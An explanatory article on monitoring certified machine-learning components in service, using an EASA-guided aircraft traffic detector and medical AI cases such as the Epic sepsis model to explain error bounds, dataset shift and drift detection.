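# Monitoring machine learning components in service after safety approval

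## What the approval of a machine learning component covers

A machine learning component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices use such components largely for perception, such as finding another aircraft in a camera image or a tumour in a scan. If a mistake could hurt people, an authority or an independent assessor usually has to approve the product before it goes into use. This approval is called certification in aviation, and its counterpart in EU product law is called conformity assessment. The maker gathers evidence for the approval under conditions it can describe, but the product then spends years in conditions that nobody fully controls. In-service monitoring means collecting and analysing data from products in use to check that the assumptions behind the approval still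 hold.

The monitoring a machine learning component needs depends on what its approval established. Aviation is a good example because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its reasoning at length in a concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of which came out in March 2024. The paper is guidance ahead of binding rules, and its term for a machine learning component is "AI/ML constituent".

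### From training data to a frozen model

Pilots of small aircraft avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. Electronic systems such as TCAS (the Traffic Collision Avoidance System) can help, but they depend on equipment in the other aircraft, which some light aircraft and drones do not carry. A camera can detect traffic without that equipment. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines a camera-based traffic detector that the Swiss company Daedalean developed. The project was joint research by EASA and Daedalean and did not approve any product, so the later stages of this example follow the route that EASA has sketched for such a product.

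A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images. Ordinary software cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network processes the tiles and outputs boxes around possible aircraft, each with a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone) and a confidence value. Ordinary software then links the boxes from successive images into tracks, which reduces false alarms and misses, and sends the tracks to the cockpit display. The network is the only learned part. In the advisory version, the pilot decides what to do.

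To build the network, developers collect images, label the aircraft in them, and split the images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the validation set to choose among candidate networks. They hold back the test set until the end, to measure the network they chose. A team that tries many candidates on the test set and keeps the one with the best score has in effect fitted the network to that set, and Cima and colleagues warn that careless reuse of the test set invalidates the guarantee.

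All learning happens on the ground. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The computer aboard the aircraft only runs the frozen model, a fixed set of weights under configuration control, so the same image should produce the same boxes on the first day and ten years later. US and European regulators both want the model to stay fixed in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with "learned" AI, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA statements quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* rule out learning in operation and allow new versions only through a controlled change process.

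As the last technical step before entry into service, engineers often compress or convert the network to fit the avionics computer, which is smaller than the training computer. They then have to show that the resulting network still performs as the tested one did.

### The conditions behind the evidence

Cima and colleagues propose limiting the detector to flight in visual weather conditions, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the nose within 30 degrees of level and the bank angle within 60 degrees. Limits like these describe the conditions in which the whole system may operate. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain and uses the term operational design domain (ODD) only for the learned part, whereas the car industry uses ODD for the whole system.

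The machine learning component needs a more detailed description of its operating conditions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the operational design domain (ODD) must contain ranges and distributions of the operating parameters, because developers use it to select data, to judge whether the data are representative and to define what happens when an input falls outside the ODD. A pilot can use a limit such as "daylight", but the network's developers would also want to specify the angle between sun and camera, the size of the other aircraft in pixels, and whether it appears against cloud or forest.

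EASA wants evidence that no gaps exist inside this domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) says that one approach EASA suggests is to divide the parameter space into small cells and check how much data each one holds. Ten parameters with ten bands each make ten billion cells, too many for any company to photograph an aircraft in each one. The company therefore has to argue which combinations matter, and its coverage extends only to the parameters that somebody thought to list.

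Developers also choose how often each condition appears in the data. The baseline detector in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), a research project on the same task, was trained on 10,000 simulated images in which the other aircraft was equally likely to be anywhere in the field of view. That is sensible for training, but real traffic is not evenly spread, so a test set built the same way would not measure the error rate for real traffic.

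### What the error rate claims

Generalization evidence is the maker's evidence that the model performs on new cases from its intended conditions as it did in testing. EASA asks for it in the form of quantifiable bounds. In the simplest version, let *P* be the distribution from which the test cases come, and let *R* be the probability that the frozen model errs on a new case from *P*. The developers test *n* independent cases and count *k* errors. A standard result in statistics (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives, with confidence 1 − δ:

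*R* ≤ *k*/*n* + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses the aircraft in 200 of 10,000 test cases. The measured error rate is 2%, and the formula gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the true rate at 95% confidence. A tighter calculation from the binomial distribution lowers that bound to about 2.3%. Both calculations require the cases to be independent. Ten thousand video frames from fifty encounters between aircraft are much closer to fifty independent cases than to ten thousand, so the correct bound would be far looser.

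Everything in the formula is conditional on *P*. Suppose 5% of the test cases had the sun low and in front of the camera, and the detector missed 12% of those and 1.5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 2%, as before. A flying school then buys the system and flies mostly early and late in the permitted day, so 30% of its cases have low sun. The detector's miss rate on these flights is 4.65%, more than double the tested figure and well above either bound. The aircraft have stayed within the approved limits and the software has not changed, but the original claim, though still true for *P*, does not hold for these flights.

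Cima and colleagues note that a guarantee on unseen data applies only if the inputs fit the distribution the developers identified from the requirements. Evidence of generalization can therefore lapse if inputs in service stop fitting that distribution. A change in the mix of familiar cases is one of several ways this can happen.

### Neither ordinary software nor a worn part

Under the standards for conventional aviation software, chiefly DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to lines of code and verify the result by testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain why this approach fails for a neural network. Nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight. The usual measure of test thoroughness, the share of the code that the tests exercise, becomes worthless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can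 score 100%. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the data rather than the code.

Conventional software can also fail when its surroundings change, but an engineer can usually write down its assumptions, such as a maximum airspeed, and have the program check them. The detector assumes that its images come from a particular distribution, which nobody can write out in full.

Hardware such as a pump wears because its material changes. Engineers can estimate the rate of wear from tests and schedule inspections to find the damage, and a new pump restores the old performance. A model's error rate can also creep up over the years, but because operating conditions have changed, not the model. The records look just like those of a worn part, yet an inspector would find the file identical to the approved one, and a fresh copy would make the same mistakes. Every aircraft that meets the new conditions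 is affected at the same time, so carrying a second copy of the same model gives little protection.

A drifting model therefore resembles a worn part in its symptom, but its cause resembles that of conventional software running outside its assumptions. The approval holder has to watch performance over time, as it would for a part that wears, but has no wear curve from which to set an interval. The remedy is to change the design or tighten the limits on use, rather than fit a spare part. Wear can also contribute to the problem, as when a scratched lens gives the network a kind of image that was missing from the training data.

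### Who sees what after entry into service

Three parties share the work once the detector is in service. The approval holder, here the avionics maker, obtained the approval and remains responsible for the design. The operator is the airline, flight school or private owner that flies the aircraft. The authority, EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States, granted the approval and can restrict or withdraw it.

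The approval holder has the training data, the test results and the model, but it has no data from flights in service unless operators send it. An operator's pilots notice when the system warns of an aircraft that turns out to be a cloud. They mostly do not notice when it misses an aircraft, because no warning appears, and if nobody happened to be looking that way, the miss leaves no trace. The operator could partly check for misses by counting the aircraft that TCAS reported and the camera missed. That check works only for traffic with the right equipment, and the camera is meant to detect traffic without it.

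The authority sees the approval file and, after approval, what it learns from reports and audits. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for them to ask applicants early, including how the applicant will detect performance degradation and data drift after deployment, and what documents, audit access and test evidence the authority needs. To measure the error rate in service, someone must have both the images and a record of what was actually in them, and by default none of the three parties has both.

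### Assurance levels and EASA's initial limit

A safety assessment assigns each item in an aviation system a development assurance level based on the harm its failure could do. Higher levels require more rigorous development and checking. In applying these levels, Issue 02 of the concept paper distinguishes supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples as the traffic detector does, from unsupervised learning, which uses no labels.

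| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning accepted at first? | Unsupervised learning accepted at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | No | No |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | No | No |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | Yes | No |
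| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Yes | Yes |

The level depends on how the component is used. Cima and colleagues describe a detector that could either advise a pilot or feed a flight computer that flies the aircraft by itself. Missing another aircraft is likely to have far worse consequences in the second case, so the level would be higher even though the network is the same.

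EASA gives two reasons for the limit: there is still little operational experience with the guidance, and some of the hardest objectives at the top levels have no accepted way of showing compliance yet. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) supports the second reason, citing a literature review which found that no single method, whether formal verification, runtime monitoring or architectural constraints, suffices at every level of criticality. A joint industry standard from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE might fill part of the gap. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication due on 31 December.

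EASA promises to revisit the limit once the field has gained experience with these techniques, but it does not specify what kind of experience would count, or how much. While the limit stands, that experience has to come from less critical functions. The FAA also started with a less critical function. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its first trial, at level D, of a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

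Two later documents could have changed this limit. The first is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's description of it in Halldale includes "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", so some limit remains, but the description does not specify which levels. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice for 2026.

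The other is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. It extends the scope to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to systems that act with a remote human or none. EASA's announcement (2026) mentions no change to the limit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Issue 02 allows no reduction for items inside a learned component. If EASA adopted this change and kept the current limit, a level B function could in principle be reduced to level C and fall within the limit. However, the summary is a second-hand account of a draft, so the limit in Issue 02 remains the better guide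 to what EASA would accept.

### Checking inputs, watching the fleet, investigating incidents

People use "monitoring" for three different activities, and the low-sun case shows why they need separating.

The first kind of monitoring takes place aboard the aircraft, on each input as it arrives. In the simplest version, which needs no machine learning, the detector receives the aircraft's height above the ground and can suppress its output below the approved minimum. A more complex version uses an out-of-distribution detector, a function that flags an image unlike those the developers used. This function has a fraction of a second to act, and can only withhold an output or warn that the system is currently unreliable. It might never flag an image at the flying school, because the training data included low-sun images. Each one looks familiar, and only their share has changed.

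Detecting a change in operating conditions or error rate since approval requires pooling data from a fleet's flights over months. Someone then has to compare the data with the figures in the approval file and decide whether any difference is more than chance. EASA calls repeating the safety analysis with such data "continuous safety assessment". The approval holder is well placed to do this work because it has the original figures, but it does not help a pilot whose detector is currently missing an aircraft.

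An investigation starts from one event, such as a near miss, and works backwards to its causes. It needs a detailed record of the images, the network's output and what the display showed over a few seconds. Fleet monitoring needs less detailed data from far more flights, so Issue 02 lists the two as separate purposes for recording. An investigator may establish that low sun hid the other aircraft from the detector, but cannot tell from a single case whether that happens once in fifty encounters or once in twenty.

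## How conditions in service depart from the approved ones

The flying school's detector did worse only because low sun had become more common. Other changes involve more than a condition becoming more common, and a few definitions help distinguish them.

Let *X* be what the model receives, such as a camera image, and *Y* the correct output, such as "aircraft" or "no aircraft". The joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of each combination of *X* and *Y*. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in this distribution.

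### Three kinds of shift

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) starts from the fact that the joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*X*) · *P*(*Y* given *X*) = *P*(*Y*) · *P*(*X* given *Y*)

*P*(*X*) is how often each input occurs, and *P*(*Y*) is how often each output is the correct one. *P*(*Y* given *X*) is how likely each output is to be correct for a particular input.

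In an input shift, which most of the literature calls covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes and *P*(*Y* given *X*) stays the same. Suppose an operator takes a traffic detector that the maker tested mostly over farmland and flies it over snow. White backgrounds become common, but an aircraft above snow should still be labelled an aircraft. Similarly, a pedestrian detector might be moved from a dry city to a rainy one, where headlights glare off wet asphalt. The model can perform worse even though the correct answers have not changed. According to *Shift Happens*, only a classifier that was already the best possible is safe from this. Real networks tend to be weaker on inputs that were rare in training, and the shift may make those inputs common. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses a separate term, sub-population shift, for a change in the mix of subgroups, and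 the flying school's extra low sun fits it well.

In an outcome shift (also "prior probability shift" or "label shift"), *P*(*Y*) changes and *P*(*X* given *Y*) stays the same. Traffic at an airfield might fall after a flying club closes, so that fewer images contain an aircraft, though the remaining aircraft look the same as before. On the road, cyclists might become more common after a city builds cycle lanes. Suppose a detector raises an alert on 95% of images that contain an aircraft and on 1% of those that do not. If the share of images containing an aircraft falls from 10% to 1%, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 91% to 49%, even though the detector performs as well as before on each kind of image.

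In a concept shift, *P*(*Y* given *X*) changes, so the same input has a different correct output. For example, if the authority raises the minimum distance behind heavy aircraft, a model that recommends the spacing between landing aircraft needs to give a different spacing for the same pair. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on street-lit roads from 30 to 20 mph. A model that had learned to infer the limit from street lights when no sign was in view would then have been wrong about streets that looked the same as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that the inputs can have the same distribution before and after such a change, in which case comparing inputs alone will not reveal it.

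The three can occur together. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) therefore reserves the term "pure covariate drift" for cases in which *P*(*Y* given *X*) does not change. This is hard to check with images, because the same image rarely appears twice, so there is usually no earlier correct output to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) handles this with optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It then compares the distributions of correct outputs within the pairs.

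### A bound on the error in service

To work out how much damage a shift of a given size can do, let *P* now be the joint distribution behind the approval evidence and *Q* the one in service. Each case has a loss between 0 (correct) and 1 (completely wrong), and *R*(*P*) and *R*(*Q*) are the average losses of the same frozen model under the two distributions. The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set of cases. It is also the smallest share of cases that would have to be replaced to turn *P* into *Q*.

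Write *z* for a case (an input with its correct output), *p*(*z*) and *q*(*z*) for its probability at approval and in service, and *L*(*z*) for the model's loss on it. Then:

*R*(*Q*) − *R*(*P*) = Σ *L*(*z*) · [*q*(*z*) − *p*(*z*)]

Cases that have become rarer make the bracket negative, so dropping them from the sum can only increase it. On the cases that have become more common, the loss is at most 1. The sum is therefore no larger than the total of *q*(*z*) − *p*(*z*) over those cases, and that total is the total variation distance. So:

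*R*(*Q*) ≤ *R*(*P*) + TV(*P*, *Q*)

If the distance is 0.01, meaning that one case in a hundred has changed, an approved error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.011, eleven times the approved figure.

The error reaches 0.011 only if the model gets every new case wrong and had got every replaced case right. If it errs on one new case in ten, and the replaced cases were typical, the error in service is about 0.002. If the new cases are no harder than the old ones, the error does not rise. At the flying school, the share of low sun rose from 5% to 30%, a distance of 0.25, so the bound on the miss rate is 27%. The actual miss rate was 4.65%. At a school that flew only in the middle of the day, the distance would have been 0.05 and the miss rate would have fallen to 1.5%. The distance measures only the share of cases that has changed, so forecasting the error also requires the error rate on those cases.

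The distance is also nearly impossible to measure for camera images. It depends on the correct outputs, which may be unknown in service, and a new camera with slightly different noise could make every image distinguishable from the old ones. The distance would then be close to 1 and the bound useless, even if the network performed as well as ever. The bound is more useful as a warning about very low approved error rates. To use it to guarantee that an error rate of 0.001 no more than doubles, the approval holder would have to show that at most one case in a thousand had changed, or one in a million for an error rate of one in a million.

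### New cameras, new software and old sensors

Some shifts begin in the product's own equipment. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, calls these "unnatural drift" if they come from faults in the data pipeline, and calls shifts from the outside world "natural drift". Hospitals have some of the best measurements of both, because a patient's record often shows later what the correct output was.

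Like the aircraft camera's network, a breast screening network processes images from a device that someone else makes and updates. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms from 2015 and 2016. The AI recommended recalling 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older Hologic scanner, and 10.9% when they came from a newer Hologic scanner. The two scanners were used on different women, so the scanner may not account for the whole difference. A Swiss comparison of three devices, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, also suggests that the device matters. Setting a separate decision threshold for each device cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third.

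A software update to imaging equipment can affect an AI's performance as much as a new machine can. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a commercial screening AI recalled about three times as many women after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, although the AI itself had not changed. Resetting the AI's threshold reduced the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the same episode and adds that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that was barely visible to people.

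An audit of 498 imaging machines in the UK found seven models, some with as many as seven software versions in use at once. One clinic had image processing settings that no other Siemens machine in the audit shared. The audit recorded settings but did not run an AI on the images, so the effect of these differences on performance is unknown. Even so, approval evidence for a model may cover only some of the machines of that model in use. Aircraft makers control such changes more tightly than clinics do, but this helps only if the engineers who approve a camera update know that the network depends on how the camera sharpens its images.

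Ageing and dirt alter images slowly. Mackenzie and colleagues list detector ageing among the things that can alter an image, but do not measure its effect on an AI. On an aircraft, likely examples are a scratched lens, insects on the glass and a sensor that gets noisier over time. Each affects one aircraft at a time, so an average over the fleet could hide it.

Satellite-navigation interference can corrupt an input while the scene stays the same. Since 2022, pilots have regularly reported jamming and false signals around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. If the traffic detector took its height above the ground from a satellite position and a terrain map, a false position could switch it off at 3,000 feet, far above its approved minimum, even though the network was working correctly.

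### New places: the Epic sepsis model

A product approved with data from some airports or cities will eventually move to others. The best-known study of such a move concerns a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the result in 2021.

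Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

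Part of the difference comes from a disagreement about *Y* rather than a shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, with Epic using billing codes alone. The inputs were also a problem, because the model used antibiotics as a predictor, as *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well in development by relying on that suspicion.

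The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%. Almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform in any one hospital.

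Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It did clearly better than the old version, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed Emory's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count came back, and in Michigan those were 30% of all sepsis cases.

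### New traffic, seasons and the passing of time

COVID-19 brought hospitals a kind of patient that could not have been in the training data of a model built in 2018. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) reports that alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals, and that at least one large academic hospital had to switch its sepsis model off. Similarly, drones and air taxis will introduce shapes that are new to a traffic detector.

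Seasonal changes are easier to foresee. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of influenza, which rises and falls each year, and a road model tested without winter data has the same problem. Weather can also change conditions within a day. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2.9 million logged predictions by another Epic model, which estimates whether patients of a New York hospital group will miss their appointments. During storms, floods and heat waves, missed appointments rose by 5.5 percentage points and the AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.646. The AUROC compares patients who miss appointments with patients who keep them, regardless of how many are in each group, so a pure outcome shift would have left it unchanged. The weather must also have changed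 which patients stayed away.

Kelly and colleagues set the mammography AI's threshold with data from 2016, then ran the AI in two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect any woman's care. After about two weeks it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the old data, so the AI still ranked women by risk as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. A new threshold brought the recall rates down to 6.7% and 10%. The trial was too small to establish how many cancers the AI would find at either threshold. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a larger study, of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, in which models that predict deaths in hospital got worse between 2016 and 2018.

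### People who respond to the system

The product itself causes some shifts. A flying school that trusts its traffic detector might send students up in hazier weather than before, though still within the limits, and the network would then receive harder images.

Noori and colleagues looked for an effect like this in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warns of failing circulation. One of its inputs is the level of lactate in the blood, which doctors measure when they are worried. In the four hours after an alarm, doctors ordered a lactate test 74% of the time, against 60% in comparison periods. If the alarms caused the extra tests, the model is changing its own future inputs. The study cannot prove that they did, because a patient who is visibly getting worse could prompt both the alarm and the test.

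Some people deliberately try to make the model fail. EASA defines an evasion attack as small changes to an input that cause large changes in the output, and gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object there. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The total variation bound is far too pessimistic for most sources of shift, but it may be about right for an attack, because the attacker picks the cases on which the model fails.

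### Gaps in the evidence and harmless shifts

A model can sometimes fail in service although nothing has changed. Suppose a particular cloud pattern, well inside the declared domain, occurs in one case in 10,000. If the developers draw 10,000 independent test cases at random, there is still a 37% chance that none contains the pattern. The network could fail on it every time and the approved error rate would still be correct, because the pattern adds at most 0.0001 to that rate. The failure reflects a gap in the evidence at approval rather than a later shift, so comparing this year's data with last year's will not reveal it.

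In a documented example from Bern, BEACON's average risk score for patients whose circulation was about to fail was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that an untested patient is probably fine. Its developers had looked for this effect before release and found little of it, but they had excluded from both training and evaluation the moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which were the moments when the effect mattered. Strictly, the bound applies, because excluding these cases made the test distribution differ from the one in service. But no change after approval caused the difference, and the remedy is to repair the original evidence.

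It is not always clear whether conditions have changed or the model was weak in some of them from the start. In New York, evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions. Patients missed 58.5% of them, while the model had predicted 31.7%. Noori and colleagues describe this as evidence of dataset shift. But they compared evening appointments with other appointments over the same eight months, so the error looks more like a sign that the model never learned this group properly. EASA uses the term "novelty" for a related problem, in which a case falls inside the operational design domain as written, but the engineers would have put it outside had they listed one more parameter. The domain description is then incomplete, and more test data of the same kind might not fix it.

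Testing every condition separately would close many gaps, but it would require many test cases. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many cases it takes to have an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10% when the true rate is 5%. A single group needs 179 cases. Fifty groups with a joint guarantee need 450 each, or 22,500 in all. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Rare conditions, almost by definition, do not supply that many cases.

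Conversely, a real shift can have hardly any effect. In March 2023 the Israeli health organisation Clalit switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood and one of 48 inputs to a model that predicts who will need hospital care. Clalit's monitoring detected the change in values within months. The change was an input shift but also partly a concept shift, because the same reading now came from a different state of health. Noori and colleagues report a simulation in which, after 18 months, about one patient in a hundred had a risk score that was off by more than one percentage point. The same change in an input that the model relied on more heavily could have had a large effect.

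According to EASA's glossary, data from a later time or a different environment are likely to be out of distribution. Much of the data a product receives in service fits that description, so the label alone doesn't show whether performance has suffered. Needless alarms can also do harm. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, cite medical monitors that went off so readily that staff stopped responding, which endangered patients. They prefer to monitor directly for safety violations, such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, rather than for every change in the data.

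## What monitoring can detect, and how fast

Whether to monitor for changes in the data or for safety violations depends partly on what the available tools can measure. An out-of-distribution detector checks individual inputs during a flight. A drift test uses many inputs together, such as those from a fleet's flights over a season, to estimate whether the inputs or the error rate have changed since approval.

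### A detector that measures feature distance

Comparing raw images does not work well. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and Cima and colleagues point out that the images a camera can actually capture occupy a small part of that space which is hard to describe. Many detectors therefore compare a much shorter list of numbers. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) explains a common method, which has four steps:

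1. Run the training images through the network and record the average activations of an inner layer. These numbers are the image's feature vector, *z*.
2. For each class *c*, such as "rotorcraft", calculate the mean vector *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
3. In service, calculate *z* for the new image and its distance from every class, and keep the smallest distance: *D* = min over *c* of √( (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*) ).
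4. Flag the image if *D* exceeds a cutoff.

The covariance matters because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value is ordinary by itself. Suppose there are two features, brightness and contrast, with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. An image one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.0. An image one standard deviation above average on brightness and one standard deviation below on contrast has a distance of 4.5.

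No cutoff separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improved the method by scaling all feature vectors to the same length, and reported a record false-positive rate of 18.4% on a set of images of objects outside the network's classes. By the usual convention, this means nearly one unfamiliar image in five passed as familiar at a cutoff that flagged 5% of familiar images. At 15 images a second, this cutoff would falsely flag a familiar image more than once every two seconds, so a practical system would have to combine flags over time. Cima and colleagues want developers to quantify the probability that unfamiliar data will pass undetected.

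*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some of these errors cannot be eliminated. The method measures whether an image's features are unusual, not whether the image comes from a different distribution. A network that has learned only to tell aeroplanes from helicopters might give a paraglider the same features as one or the other, and then no cutoff would separate it from them.

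### Trials on a drone and on traffic signs

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested two kinds of input monitoring in flight in October 2022. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve flights of a six-rotor drone over mannequins, which stood in for people on an air taxi's landing site. A neural network searched the drone's images for people. The network's operational design domain (ODD) was 20 to 50 metres above the ground, at up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The team deliberately broke these limits on several flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random 587 of them by hand.

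Across all labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In images taken inside the ODD, those figures were 96% and 87%. Simple limits on height, speed and angle, which need no machine learning, therefore removed many of the errors. But the size of the improvement depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the limits, and the network still missed 13% of the mannequins when the drone was within them.

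For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty sensor. Their image monitor calculates brightness, saturation, entropy (as a stand-in for contrast) and the amount of edges. Only the edge value changed much. It stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would have separated the two groups completely. The team had chosen the four properties after interviewing experts, and the monitor would have missed the blur if they had left out edges. One fault on one flight is not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate over scenes that naturally have few edges, such as fresh snow.

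SafeML, a method that researchers at the University of Hull helped develop, uses statistical distances to compare new inputs with training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that reads German traffic signs in a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. For each colour channel, SafeML compares the pixel values of a new image with those of the training images in the class that the network chose. It calculates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. It then uses random resampling to get a p-value, the share of resamples with a distance at least as large as the one measured, and flags the image if the p-value for any channel is 0.01 or less.

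In a table of ten cases, SafeML flagged all six signs that the network had misread, but also two of the four it had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues mention occasional missed errors too. Ten cases are far too few to estimate either error rate, and the researchers concentrated on misread signs. The false-alarm rate in ordinary driving could be high, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than a large pool of photographs. Pixel values also contain no information about position, so the test can barely distinguish a "30" sign from an "80" sign. A false alarm can needlessly switch the vehicle to a simpler form of cruise control. With speed and distance normal, one flag raised the estimated probability of a critical failure from 4% to 54%, enough to trigger the switch.

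### A drift test that tracks errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a drift test that ignores changes in the data unless they increase the error rate. It needs labelled cases from service, meaning cases for which the correct output is known, and works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance *ε*, the increase in the error rate that is acceptable, and *δ*, the acceptable probability of a false alarm.
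2. From the test results at approval, calculate an upper confidence bound *U* on the approved error rate, with a probability of at most *δ*/2 that it is too low.
3. Whenever new labelled cases arrive, update a lower confidence bound *L* on the average error rate since entry into service.
4. Raise an alarm if *L* > *U* + *ε*.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one look at the data. Someone who runs a fresh test at the 5% level every month for three years has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap because such a test will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid it with a wider bound *L*, which has a probability of at most *δ*/2 of ever being too high, however often it is checked. If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising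 an alarm is therefore at most *δ*.

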